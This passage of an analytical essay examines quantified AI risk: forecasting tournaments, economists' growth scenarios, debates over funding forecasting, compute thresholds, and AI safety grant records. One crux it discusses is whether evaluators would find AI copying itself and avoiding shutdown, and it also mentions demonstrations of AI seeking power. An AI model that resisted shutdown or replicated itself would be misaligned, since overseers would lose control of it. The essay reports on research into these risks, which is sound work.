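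Another worry is that numbers make people overconfident. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals. Decision-makers who received numbers instead of words were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, the opposite of what critics of numbers usually fear. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating.

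This second result is consistent with the tournament, where many forecasters claimed complete certainty and rounding sometimes reduced their errors by making extreme forecasts more moderate. Training may help, since the tournament's hour-long course improved people's accuracy, but many of the probabilities of AI catastrophe in circulation come from researchers who answered a survey or an interviewer's question and may never have had a forecast scored. The experiments give some reason to think that asking such people for a number makes their opinions firmer, and less reason to think that a funder who reads the number will act rashly on it. However, national security professionals deciding about familiar kinds of operation may read probabilities more carefully than a board hearing about transformative AI for the first time.

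Readers can also be wrong about what a number measures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been rapid. The average expert's answer was 23%, and the institute's first account presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate would also answer 23% if she expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After titotal and others pointed out the problem, the institute corrected its report and the post that became *Introducing LEAP*. The panellists had answered honestly, and rounding 23% to 20% or adding a range would not have helped, because readers had the wrong question in mind.

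## Whether explicit numbers expose and discipline disagreement

Explicit numbers could help people argue about AI even if nobody can check the numbers for decades. They could reveal that people disagree, show what they disagree about, and lead someone to change their mind or a decision. A couple who write down different estimates of their house's value will see at once that they disagree, but they may not know why, and both may keep their original figures.

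### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. From June to October 2022, its 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and revised both in teams over four stages. Prizes for good explanations gave participants a reason to share their best arguments.

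Nobody can pay out a prize in 2022 for a forecast about 2100. For dates after 2030, participants therefore also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the organisers scored them on that. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
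| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

An intelligence analyst using the official verbal scale would probably call both 0.38% and 3% "remote", which would hide an eightfold disagreement. The relative gap is wider for nearer dates, with the experts' figure for extinction about 37 times the superforecasters' for 2050 and 200 times for 2030.

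The tournament did much less to change minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other. They think this would be more puzzling if participants were methodically weighing faint clues about the distant future than if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, knowing that no score would embarrass them any time soon. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which would have been hard to detect without explicit numbers.

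A more charitable explanation is that most participants had already heard the main arguments. But they still learned that many capable people disagreed with them, which is also evidence. A superforecaster who thought the two groups equally likely to be right would have raised her estimate to about 1.7%, the average of the two medians, and an expert who thought so would have lowered his to the same figure. The two groups were later about equally accurate on the short-run questions, so neither had much reason to think itself the better judge. A funder with no stake in either group can average the two medians herself.

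The scores for predicting other people's answers don't show who is right about 2100. People who scored well tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth of experts, the median for extinction was 0.24%, though that group had only five people. Superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts together. Scoring people this way may just reward them for knowing what Keynes called the conventional judgment, whether or not that judgment has any basis.

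Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several risks. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 nearly twice as likely as one from AI (4% against 2.13%), but they may have seen AI as more underfunded. They put nuclear risk first only in a survey after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending. A funder choosing her next grant could have got the same advice from both groups without deciding between their estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

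### Looking for the source of the gap

Superforecasters and experts may differ partly because they disagree about whether very capable AI will arrive in time to matter. In the survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so timing explains only a little of the gap. The comparison is rough because the new question, unlike the original, didn't say that AI had to be the cause.

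The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more determined search in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists recommended the worried experts, who were far more worried than the experts in the tournament. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worriers' fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard weren't the reason they changed their estimates.

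But the project did clarify where the two sides disagree. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They also gave similar probabilities, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worriers, to a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including steep falls in population or well-being. The median worrier expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore partly about how soon it will be, though only partly, because the thousand-year question covers outcomes that the question about 2100 leaves out.

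Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would on average close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

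Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a worrier who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a one-in-four chance that METR will find such abilities. She would raise her estimate to 40% if it did and lower it to 20% if it didn't, so on average she expects to stay at 25%. A sceptic who agrees about the one-in-four chance expects the same of her, while one who thinks the chance is only 5% expects her to end up at 21% on average. So two people can expect a question to bring them closer only if they disagree about its answer, and these groups apparently disagree mostly about what happens after 2030.

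The best cruxes also differed between the groups. The worriers cared most about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability are constantly debated, but they were weak cruxes for both groups. Funding better forecasts of them might improve accuracy without narrowing the disagreement.

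The Forecasting Research Institute thinks misunderstanding was not the main problem, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worriers' position left out the claim that opened the worriers' own summary, that survival requires many things to go right. Lifland had raised the same issue about Carlsmith's report. This choice of framing can greatly change an estimate, so the sceptics may have missed one of the main reasons for the gap.

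People in other fields also find it hard to change an opponent's mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar valued the joint studies for showing when each side's intuition held. Nobody can run a joint study of a catastrophe in 2100, so the people arguing about AI had to rely mostly on arguments.

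### What economists disagree about

Disagreements about growth are easier to take apart, because forecasters can say what they expect under different assumptions about AI. For their 2026 survey, Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day;
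- moderate progress, in which it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots can wash dishes as fast as people;
- rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely it is used. Participants gave each scenario a probability, then forecast growth overall and within each scenario. The table shows each group's average probability of moderate or rapid progress, taken from Karger and colleagues' summary of the survey. It also shows each group's median forecasts for annual US growth, averaged over the five years before each date.

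| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2030 if progress is rapid | Growth to 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

AI experts and economists gave similar overall forecasts for 2030, but their conditional forecasts show that AI experts expect much more growth from rapid progress than economists do, at least by 2050. Even the AI experts' 5.3% is far below the 20–30% that some growth models produce. The economists' own ranges are also wide. For 2050 under rapid progress, the median economist gave an 80% chance that growth would fall between 1% and 7%.

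Karger and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in the economists' forecasts for 2030 comes from disagreement about AI, and how much from disagreement about its effects. Imagine picking a scenario at random according to its probability, then an economist, then a growth rate from the range that economist thinks possible in that scenario. The results would have a standard deviation of about 1.49 percentage points. The variance, which is the square of that, splits into two parts:

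total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages.

Each part splits again, into uncertainty in one economist's mind and differences between economists. This gives four shares:

| Source of variation in 2030 growth forecasts | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
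| Differences between scenarios in each economist's own forecasts | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists that comes from the scenarios | 0.3% |

Most of the variation in economists' growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between economists. Within a scenario, that uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, while economists' central expectations have a standard deviation of about 0.6. Of the disagreement between economists, the share about how AI would affect growth is about fifty times the share about how capable AI will be. Karger and colleagues take this as evidence against Cunningham's view that people who disagree about growth mostly disagree about AI.

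The published forecasts show roughly why the last share is so small. The middle half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%, and they typically expect growth to be about one percentage point higher in that scenario than otherwise. Going from the bottom to the top of that range therefore adds only about 0.13 points to expected growth. The middle half of their forecasts for growth under rapid progress runs from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points.

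Rather than focusing on what AI will be able to do in 2030, researchers could probably do more to settle the argument among these economists by studying how quickly firms adopt AI, what stays scarce when they do, and how governments respond. The economists' written reasons for expecting modest growth were mostly of this kind. They cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

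But the result depends on who answered. Disagreement about capabilities explains little of the disagreement about growth because these economists think that even very capable AI would add only about a point to growth. If they all thought that rapid progress would bring 30% growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% would add about 3.7 points to expected growth, and disagreement about AI could easily explain most of the disagreement about growth. The decomposition therefore describes a dispute among people who mostly reject explosive growth, and it is much less informative about their dispute with people who expect it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their final sample, 121 of the 4,866 experts they contacted, may not include the most extreme views in the AI industry.

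The scenarios are also coarse. Two economists can both assume rapid progress while one imagines AI that barely fits the description and the other imagines AI far beyond it. Any difference in their growth forecasts then counts as disagreement about economics, although it is about AI. Each scenario also combines programming with robotics, which may not advance together. Judging by METR's latest time horizons, the programming part of the slow scenario for 2030 may already be close to coming true, regardless of progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

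Participants gave ranges only for the rapid scenario and for growth overall, so the analysis has to merge slow and moderate progress into one scenario. Using the economists' median forecasts of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% for the three scenarios, the difference between rapid progress and the other two combined explains about 5% of the variance, as in the published result. Separating all three raises this to about 8.5%. It would also raise the 0.3%, because economists disagreed widely about the chance of slow progress, but probably to no more than 2%. The finding for 2030 therefore doesn't depend on merging the scenarios.

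The finding is weaker for 2050 because the scenarios specify AI's abilities only up to 2030. Economists who agree about 2030 may still disagree about how AI will develop over the next twenty years, and the analysis would again count this as disagreement about economics. For the share of adults in the labour force, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 11.6% of the variance in 2030 and 39.7% in 2050, and some of that increase may reflect disagreement about AI.

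The exercise also exposed inconsistencies that verbal answers would have hidden. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists gave ranges for the economy overall that were too narrow, given how likely they thought rapid progress was and how uncertain they were about the economy if it happened. Karger and colleagues had to leave these answers out of the decomposition, although some of the inconsistencies may come from the curves they fitted to the answers.

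The forecasts also help to show which disagreements aren't about forecasts. Economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any of the five other policies in the survey, but only 13.7% of them supported it. Among the public, 57.1% supported it, even though their forecasts for growth and participation were only modestly different from the economists'. Economists also expected more generous unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or participation, but 62.3% supported it. Better forecasts of growth would probably do little to settle disagreements like these.

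### Whether forecasts change decisions

Marcus Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), he estimates that effective altruist funders have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argues that it has achieved little. Other grants have gotten hens out of cages and reduced deaths from malaria, but he sees no comparable examples of forecasts that demonstrably improved a decision. He accepts that funders should sometimes support projects that are unlikely to succeed, but thinks they also have to stop when those projects fail.

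Abramovitch suspects that forecasting keeps getting funded because it is fun and part of the movement's culture. He thinks people who revise a probability from 57% to 53% feel they are improving the world's knowledge when they are mostly playing a game. If forecasts were so useful, he says, funders would pay for answers to important questions, but most of the money has gone to platforms and tools. He thinks asking three smart people for their opinions would usually be more informative than a prediction market on a distant question.

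His total is approximate. He listed the Swift Centre among the organisations that had received millions, but it replied that it hadn't and that it earns most of its income from clients, and he accepted the correction. One researcher pointed out in the comments that asking three smart people is also a small forecasting exercise, and that we know only from studies of forecasting that averaging as few as five opinions removes much of the error.

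Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that he shares many of Abramovitch's concerns and that forecasting research has had far less impact than he hoped. But he thinks it has influenced important decisions. His clearest public example is a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, for better AI benchmarks. Forecasters in the persuasion tournament had expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks had little bearing on the disagreement about AI's impact. Rosenberg says he was told that these findings played a role in the programme, and its public description cites the tournament.

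This case is a counterexample to the claim that forecasts never reach decision-makers, and what people disagreed over was as useful a finding as any single probability. It is weaker evidence that the forecasts improved the decision. Anyone who extended the trend in benchmark scores could have seen that the tests would soon be too easy, and the funder might have launched the programme without the forecasts. Coefficient Giving has also paid for the institute's research, so it was more likely than most organisations to read it.

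Rosenberg's other examples are harder to assess. He says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards they need as their models become more capable, and has advised senior US national security officials, but that he can't publish most of the details. Confidentiality is normal in such work, so the lack of public evidence doesn't show that nothing happened. But outsiders can't tell whether the advice changed a decision or just supported one already made, or whether any change was for the better. One commenter suspected that helping AI companies does more harm than good.

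Rosenberg compares his institute to think tanks and to organisations that publish data for everyone, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to trace. He argues that governments and philanthropists are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy, so it is reasonable to spend a small fraction of that on understanding the subject better. If the total were $5 billion, $100 million of forecasting would pay for itself by making the rest about 2% more effective. That seems achievable, but the same argument would justify almost any research on AI, and it doesn't show that forecasting is the best way to get that improvement.

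A superforecaster on the staff of Founders Pledge, another funder of forecasting, took a position between the two. This person knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a 63% forecast than to a 65% one, and thought further spending on such precision probably wasn't worthwhile. In their view, the better reason to fund forecasting is that it makes people choose useful questions, bring out important disagreements, break their reasoning into parts, and write down estimates that they can revise as events unfold. Almost everyone the staff member interviewed before recommending a grant to a think tank saw accurate forecasts as something like a side effect of this process.

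If that is right, a rough number may provide most of the benefit of an exact one, and an organisation could benefit from forecasting even if its forecasts were mediocre. But that benefit would be harder to check, because better conversations can't be scored the way forecasts can. Coefficient Giving has closed its separate forecasting fund, which granted $15.9 million in 2025, so future proposals may have to compete with other kinds of work. Abramovitch still expects the funder to spend at least $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027. The researcher who defended averaging is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. Comparing the choices of decision-makers who receive forecasts with the choices of those who don't would provide better evidence than a list of clients or a lack of famous successes.

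## Whether quantification steers funders toward what can be measured

Abramovitch complains that forecasts hardly ever change what funders do. People who worry about measurability bias have nearly the opposite complaint, which is that numbers influence funding too much. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some things that affect AI risk, such as computing power, are much easier to count than others, such as a regulator's independence.
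2. Researchers build their models from what they can count, and leave the rest out or hold it constant.
3. Funders rely on these models when they judge what is important.
4. Funders give more money to what they think is important.
5. So whatever is hard to count gets less money than it would if funders judged importance in some other way.

There is good evidence that the models favor what can be measured. Cotra based her biological anchors on compute partly because it is easy to count, and most growth models treat laws and politics as constants. Funders clearly pay for what they think is important, but it is doubtful whether they rely on the models to judge importance. A funder can notice that a model omits politics and pay for political work anyway.

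The streetlight effect is named after an old joke in which a drunk man looks for his keys under a streetlight, although he lost them in the park, because "this is where the light is". It describes where people search, so it could explain why researchers model compute and not courts. People who then draw conclusions from that search can commit the McNamara fallacy, which the pollster Daniel Yankelovich named in a 1971 speech after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War. They start by measuring whatever is easy to measure, which Yankelovich thought was fine as far as it went. Then they ignore everything else or give it an arbitrary value, presume that it can't be important, and end up saying that it doesn't exist. McNamara reportedly pencilled an "x-factor" onto his list of measures for the war at a general's suggestion, then erased it when the general told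 him it meant the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese.

Searching under the light can be sensible for someone who isn't sure where he lost his keys. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they are in the park, where it is dark and he would find them only 10% of the time. There is a 20% chance that they are under the light, where he would find them 90% of the time. Searching under the light first gives him an 18% chance of success, compared with 8% in the park. If he finds nothing, he should search the park next, because his chance of success there is now about 10%, compared with 2% if he searches under the light again. Similarly, a funder could be right to fund compute research first but wrong to continue once researchers have answered the easy questions. She commits the McNamara fallacy only if she concludes that courts and regulators matter less because nobody has quantified their importance.

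### Why compute attracts policymakers

Compute is the main example in this dispute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can use it to govern AI because it has four useful properties:

- it is detectable, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity;
- it is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them;
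- it is quantifiable, because people can count chips and measure how fast they are;
- a few companies dominate several steps of its supply chain.

They rate compute on each property against the other things that go into making AI.

| Ingredient | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
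| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Of the properties on which compute is rated, only quantifiability is measurability in the ordinary sense, and compute would still rate highest without it. Excludability and the concentrated supply chain explain why a government might expect to control compute as well as count it. One company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes the large majority of the chips. A customs officer enforcing an export ban must be able to stop a shipment but doesn't need an exact count of arithmetic operations. Algorithms are harder to control because people can copy them easily. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed for this reason.

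How easily something can be detected is closer to how easily it can be measured. A cluster of 20,000 advanced chips draws more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But some data centres may be underground, and finding one doesn't show what it is running.

A funder could therefore favour compute because she thinks it offers control. But these ratings come from people making the case for governing compute, who acknowledge that their focus on deep learning biases them towards finding compute important. The ratings also compare compute only with the other ingredients of AI, so they could explain why a funder prefers a project on chips to one on data, but not why she prefers it to one on courts or elections.

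Controls on compute also need institutions to run them. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of AI chips, whose accuracy would depend on the officials who checked it. They warn that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power. So a grant to design such a register would partly fund institutional work, even if the grant's title mentioned only chips.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

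Measurability matters more in the argument for compute thresholds, which apply rules only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

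Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to work. None of the policies included a reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another figure. When she wrote, no model in use had reached the American threshold, but much smaller models were already producing toxic text and leaking private data.

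She also points to small models that outperform far larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily beats BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). This evidence is weaker than it looks because training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model trained on much more text can use as much compute as a large one.

Hooker wants to keep using numbers but improve them. She proposes a threshold that changes each year with the models that companies release, and an index that combines several measures of performance. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, comes closer to the claim about funding. In it, Cohere, the AI company whose research lab she then headed, warns that thresholds could divert people and resources from the risks AI already poses.

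Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, respond to Hooker by name. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and think regulators should use it mainly as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely. The findings of that examination should then mostly determine what the developer must do. They concede that risk estimates and tests of a model's abilities are better guides, but these are much harder to produce and aren't available to regulators until the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate training compute in advance.

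Suppose a regulator can examine only 20 of 100 new models, and that 5 of the 100 are dangerous. If she picked at random, she would find one of the five on average. If the 20 models with the most compute include four of the five, filtering by compute is very useful, even though compute is weak evidence about any single model. Declaring the other 80 safe would be a small instance of the McNamara fallacy.

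A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse filter over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes improving algorithms as the most widely discussed threat to policies based on compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Alexander reports for recent years, what takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. More developers can also afford to exceed the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. So a fixed threshold can burden a regulator with too many models and still miss dangerous ones.

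Fine-tuning and similar enhancements after the main training run weaken the link further. According to Heim and Koessler, they can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold, could therefore be as capable as one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶, well above the American threshold. Counting the operations used for fine-tuning wouldn't account for this improvement, since they usually make up only about 1% of the total.

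Users can also give a model more computing time when they run it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it, though the extra time eventually stops helping unless researchers find better ways to use it. To account for this, a threshold would have to depend on how people use each model, which is much harder to measure than how a company trained it.

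Regulators have therefore accepted a worse proxy for risk partly because they can measure it. That seems defensible for a filter they keep under review. It is also a decision by lawmakers about one rule, and a funder could support it while spending most of her money on something else.

### What the grant records show

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Its 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field. The 2026 total should pass $1 billion. The post gives no separate figure for policy.

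A list of 25 grants from 2025 in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* has more detail. Open Philanthropy put 24 of them under that single label. Sorting them by title gives roughly this division:

| Apparent purpose | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance research and policy training | 4 | $9.3 million | 33% |
| Measuring AI's abilities, trends and effects | 6 | $8.5 million | 31% |
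| Technical safety research and training | 10 | $4.8 million | 17% |
| Advocacy on catastrophic risks | 2 | $2.9 million | 10% |
| Chip export controls | 1 | $0.2 million | 1% |
| Unclear from the title | 2 | $2.1 million | 8% |

The funder appears to support more than what can be measured, since governance and advocacy together received more than measurement did. The advocacy grants were $2.32 million to Global Shield and $580,236 to Good Ancestors Policy, and the largest grant on the list was $5.4 million for an AI governance initiative at Oxford.

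But the list is a small sample. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest that relies partly on best guesses, puts the funder's AI safety grants in 2025 at about $400 million across 226 grants, so the 25 on the list make up about a ninth of the grants and 7% of the money. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation doing alignment research. That one grant is nearly six times the value of the whole list and could overturn any pattern in it.

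Critics could make a better case from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, including compute. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists grants from Coefficient Giving totalling about $21.8 million between June 2022 and April 2025. Another $2.74 million followed in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres. Coefficient Giving has since approved a three-year, $68 million renewal, partly for new work on the economics of AI.

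Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records $11.5 million over two years for a think tank. Epoch AI will receive about four times as much per year, and its annual funding will also exceed what Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund granted in 2025.

The table's categories are rough, because some grantees do more than one kind of work. That think tank works on AI policy, compute governance and international governance, and outsiders can't tell how its general support is divided among them. The table counts the Centre for the Governance of AI's $3 million in general support as governance, but Heim and Koessler wrote their defence of compute thresholds there. It counts Epoch AI's grants as measurement, but Epoch AI has also advised the EU AI Office and the British government. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks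 from transformative AI* invites applications on forecasting, governance and the economics of AI through the same programme.

The word "compute" is ambiguous in these records. Epoch AI received $600,000 in July 2026 as a compute budget, which presumably pays for processing time and is not evidence of what the funder thinks drives AI risk. Dates can also be unreliable. Epoch AI dates a grant of $4,132,488 to April 2024, while Open Philanthropy labelled a grant of the same amount "2025". Anyone charting spending by year would have to choose between the two dates.

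The strongest evidence against the claim is more recent. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (July 2026) announced that Watney, who co-founded a Washington think tank, would lead the organization's work on US AI policy. He says in it that almost every policy goal "runs through wiser, more capable institutions", many of which don't exist yet.

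His team's goals include building institutional capacity and bipartisan coalitions. Coefficient Giving expects new AI policy grantmakers to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, according to its job advertisement *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. It had already hired a former congressional adviser in March, according to its *Zachary Atran*. In June it added someone to lead strategic communications grants, whose background is described in its *Samantha Wright*.

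Other funders have moved the same way. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes US policy advocacy as one of the underfunded areas that its AI team supported in 2025.

Some of this is still only planned, and nobody has published the total that institutions received. But coalitions and strategic communications are about as hard to measure as anything a philanthropist can fund. The same is arguably true of alignment research, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant.

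### Researchers, advocates and informal judgement

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund. In 2025 he estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He thinks the ratio should be reversed because many good proposals already exist but hardly anyone is turning them into bills and persuading legislators to pass them.

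He looked for the cause in staff backgrounds at five large funders. He found one clear expert in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. He counted these as 100%, 50% and 15% of an expert, which gave the equivalent of 5 political experts, against 19 researchers. The weights are invented, but the imbalance doesn't depend on them. If every borderline case counts as a political expert and none as a researcher, there are still 16.5 researchers to 7.5 experts.

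Green-Lowe also found that these funders rely on informal judgement and apply no formal scoring criteria to most governance applications. Several of them corrected details in his draft, but he says none of the corrections changed this conclusion. Coefficient Giving's own account is mostly consistent with this. Its *Request for Proposals* for an AI governance programme that closed in January 2026 describes a "holistic" assessment. It lists considerations such as track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but assigns them no points. The funder has also made it easier to approve grants quickly. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation.

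These findings support the claim that funding tilts towards research, but they are evidence against quantification as the cause. If grantmakers don't score applications, no application can win by scoring well on what is easy to count. Research also isn't obviously easier to measure than advocacy. Green-Lowe asks what it would mean to call a governance paper successful, and an advocate's meetings with officials are as easy to count as a paper's citations.

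He wants funders to use more numbers. He used to help run grant competitions for homelessness services, where a rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. He thinks a similar system would make it harder for AI funders to favour whatever feels familiar. They could still overrule the score if they explained why.

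His remedy risks measurability bias, since those competitions tied points to countable results wherever possible. An advocacy group that earned points for meeting with congressional staff would probably hold more meetings, whether or not the meetings helped pass a law. But he is right that a written score at least lets outsiders see what a funder values and object to it.

Numbers could still influence funders before any applications arrive. The head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving gives shorter timelines as one reason for spending more, but adds that most of the work would be worth doing on long timelines too. The governance programme excluded work without major relevance to catastrophic risks from AI. Forecasts may therefore influence how much money goes to AI and which political questions qualify for it. This would favour work that seems relevant to a catastrophe, whether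 or not it is easy to measure.

### Other reasons to avoid politics

Green-Lowe's explanation is that people with research backgrounds find research easier to appreciate and often know the researchers who apply. If he is right, Coefficient Giving's political appointments of 2026 should move money towards politics, even though institutions are no easier to measure than they were in 2025. The plan to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year fits that prediction. But Coefficient Giving may have made the appointments because its priorities had already changed.

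US tax law gives funders another reason for caution. Donors can deduct gifts to 501(c)(3) charities, which can do only limited lobbying, but not gifts to 501(c)(4) groups, which can lobby much more freely. A discussion of *Stop donating to AI safety research* includes the point that a group's legal status affects who else will fund it. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* describes several advocacy groups that are seeking money from individuals, as one would expect if large funders were holding back.

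The law can explain a shortage of money for lobbying, but not for training officials, studying how courts handle new technology or writing the history of a regulator, because an ordinary charity can do all of these. If they are also short of money, there must be another cause.

A funder may also avoid politics because she doubts that her money would change much. This doubt is hard to separate from a preference for measurable projects, because when data is lacking, a project's effects are hard to measure and its chances of success are hard to judge. Even an unbiased funder would shrink a noisy estimate towards her prior, and so could reasonably prefer the well-measured project.

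Political risk also matters, since a funder identified with one party may lose influence when the other wins. Supporting Epoch AI carries little political risk because it doesn't lobby or recommend policies. It also produces many numbers, so the large grants it has received fit both explanations equally well.

### Whether institutions resist measurement

Political scientists have been putting numbers on institutions for decades, although the argument began with the premise that institutions are hard to count. The Polity project scores countries from −10 for complete autocracy to +10 for complete democracy. V-Dem has experts rate hundreds of features of each country's politics, including the independence of its courts, and publishes uncertainty ranges with the scores. The World Bank rates government effectiveness and regulatory quality, also with margins of error.

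These measures have well-known faults. Someone has to choose how to weight the components, and many of the scores rest on opinion. Critics of the World Bank's ratings argue that people think better of a government when the economy has recently grown. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found that experts' ratings showed democracy declining around the world over the previous decade, while more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little change. Either the experts had become more pessimistic or the indicators did not capture subtler damage.

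Some governments also changed their rules to climb the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, which the Bank dropped in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several countries. Hooker worries that developers could similarly game compute thresholds by exploiting vague rules about which operations count.

National scores are probably too coarse for AI policy. A country's rule-of-law rating is weak evidence of whether its AI regulator can hire engineers. But somebody could count the regulator's technical staff, the number who leave each year, the investigations it finishes and the penalties upheld on appeal. The premise should therefore be only that institutions are harder to measure than compute, and much of that difference may be because fewer people working on AI have tried to measure them.

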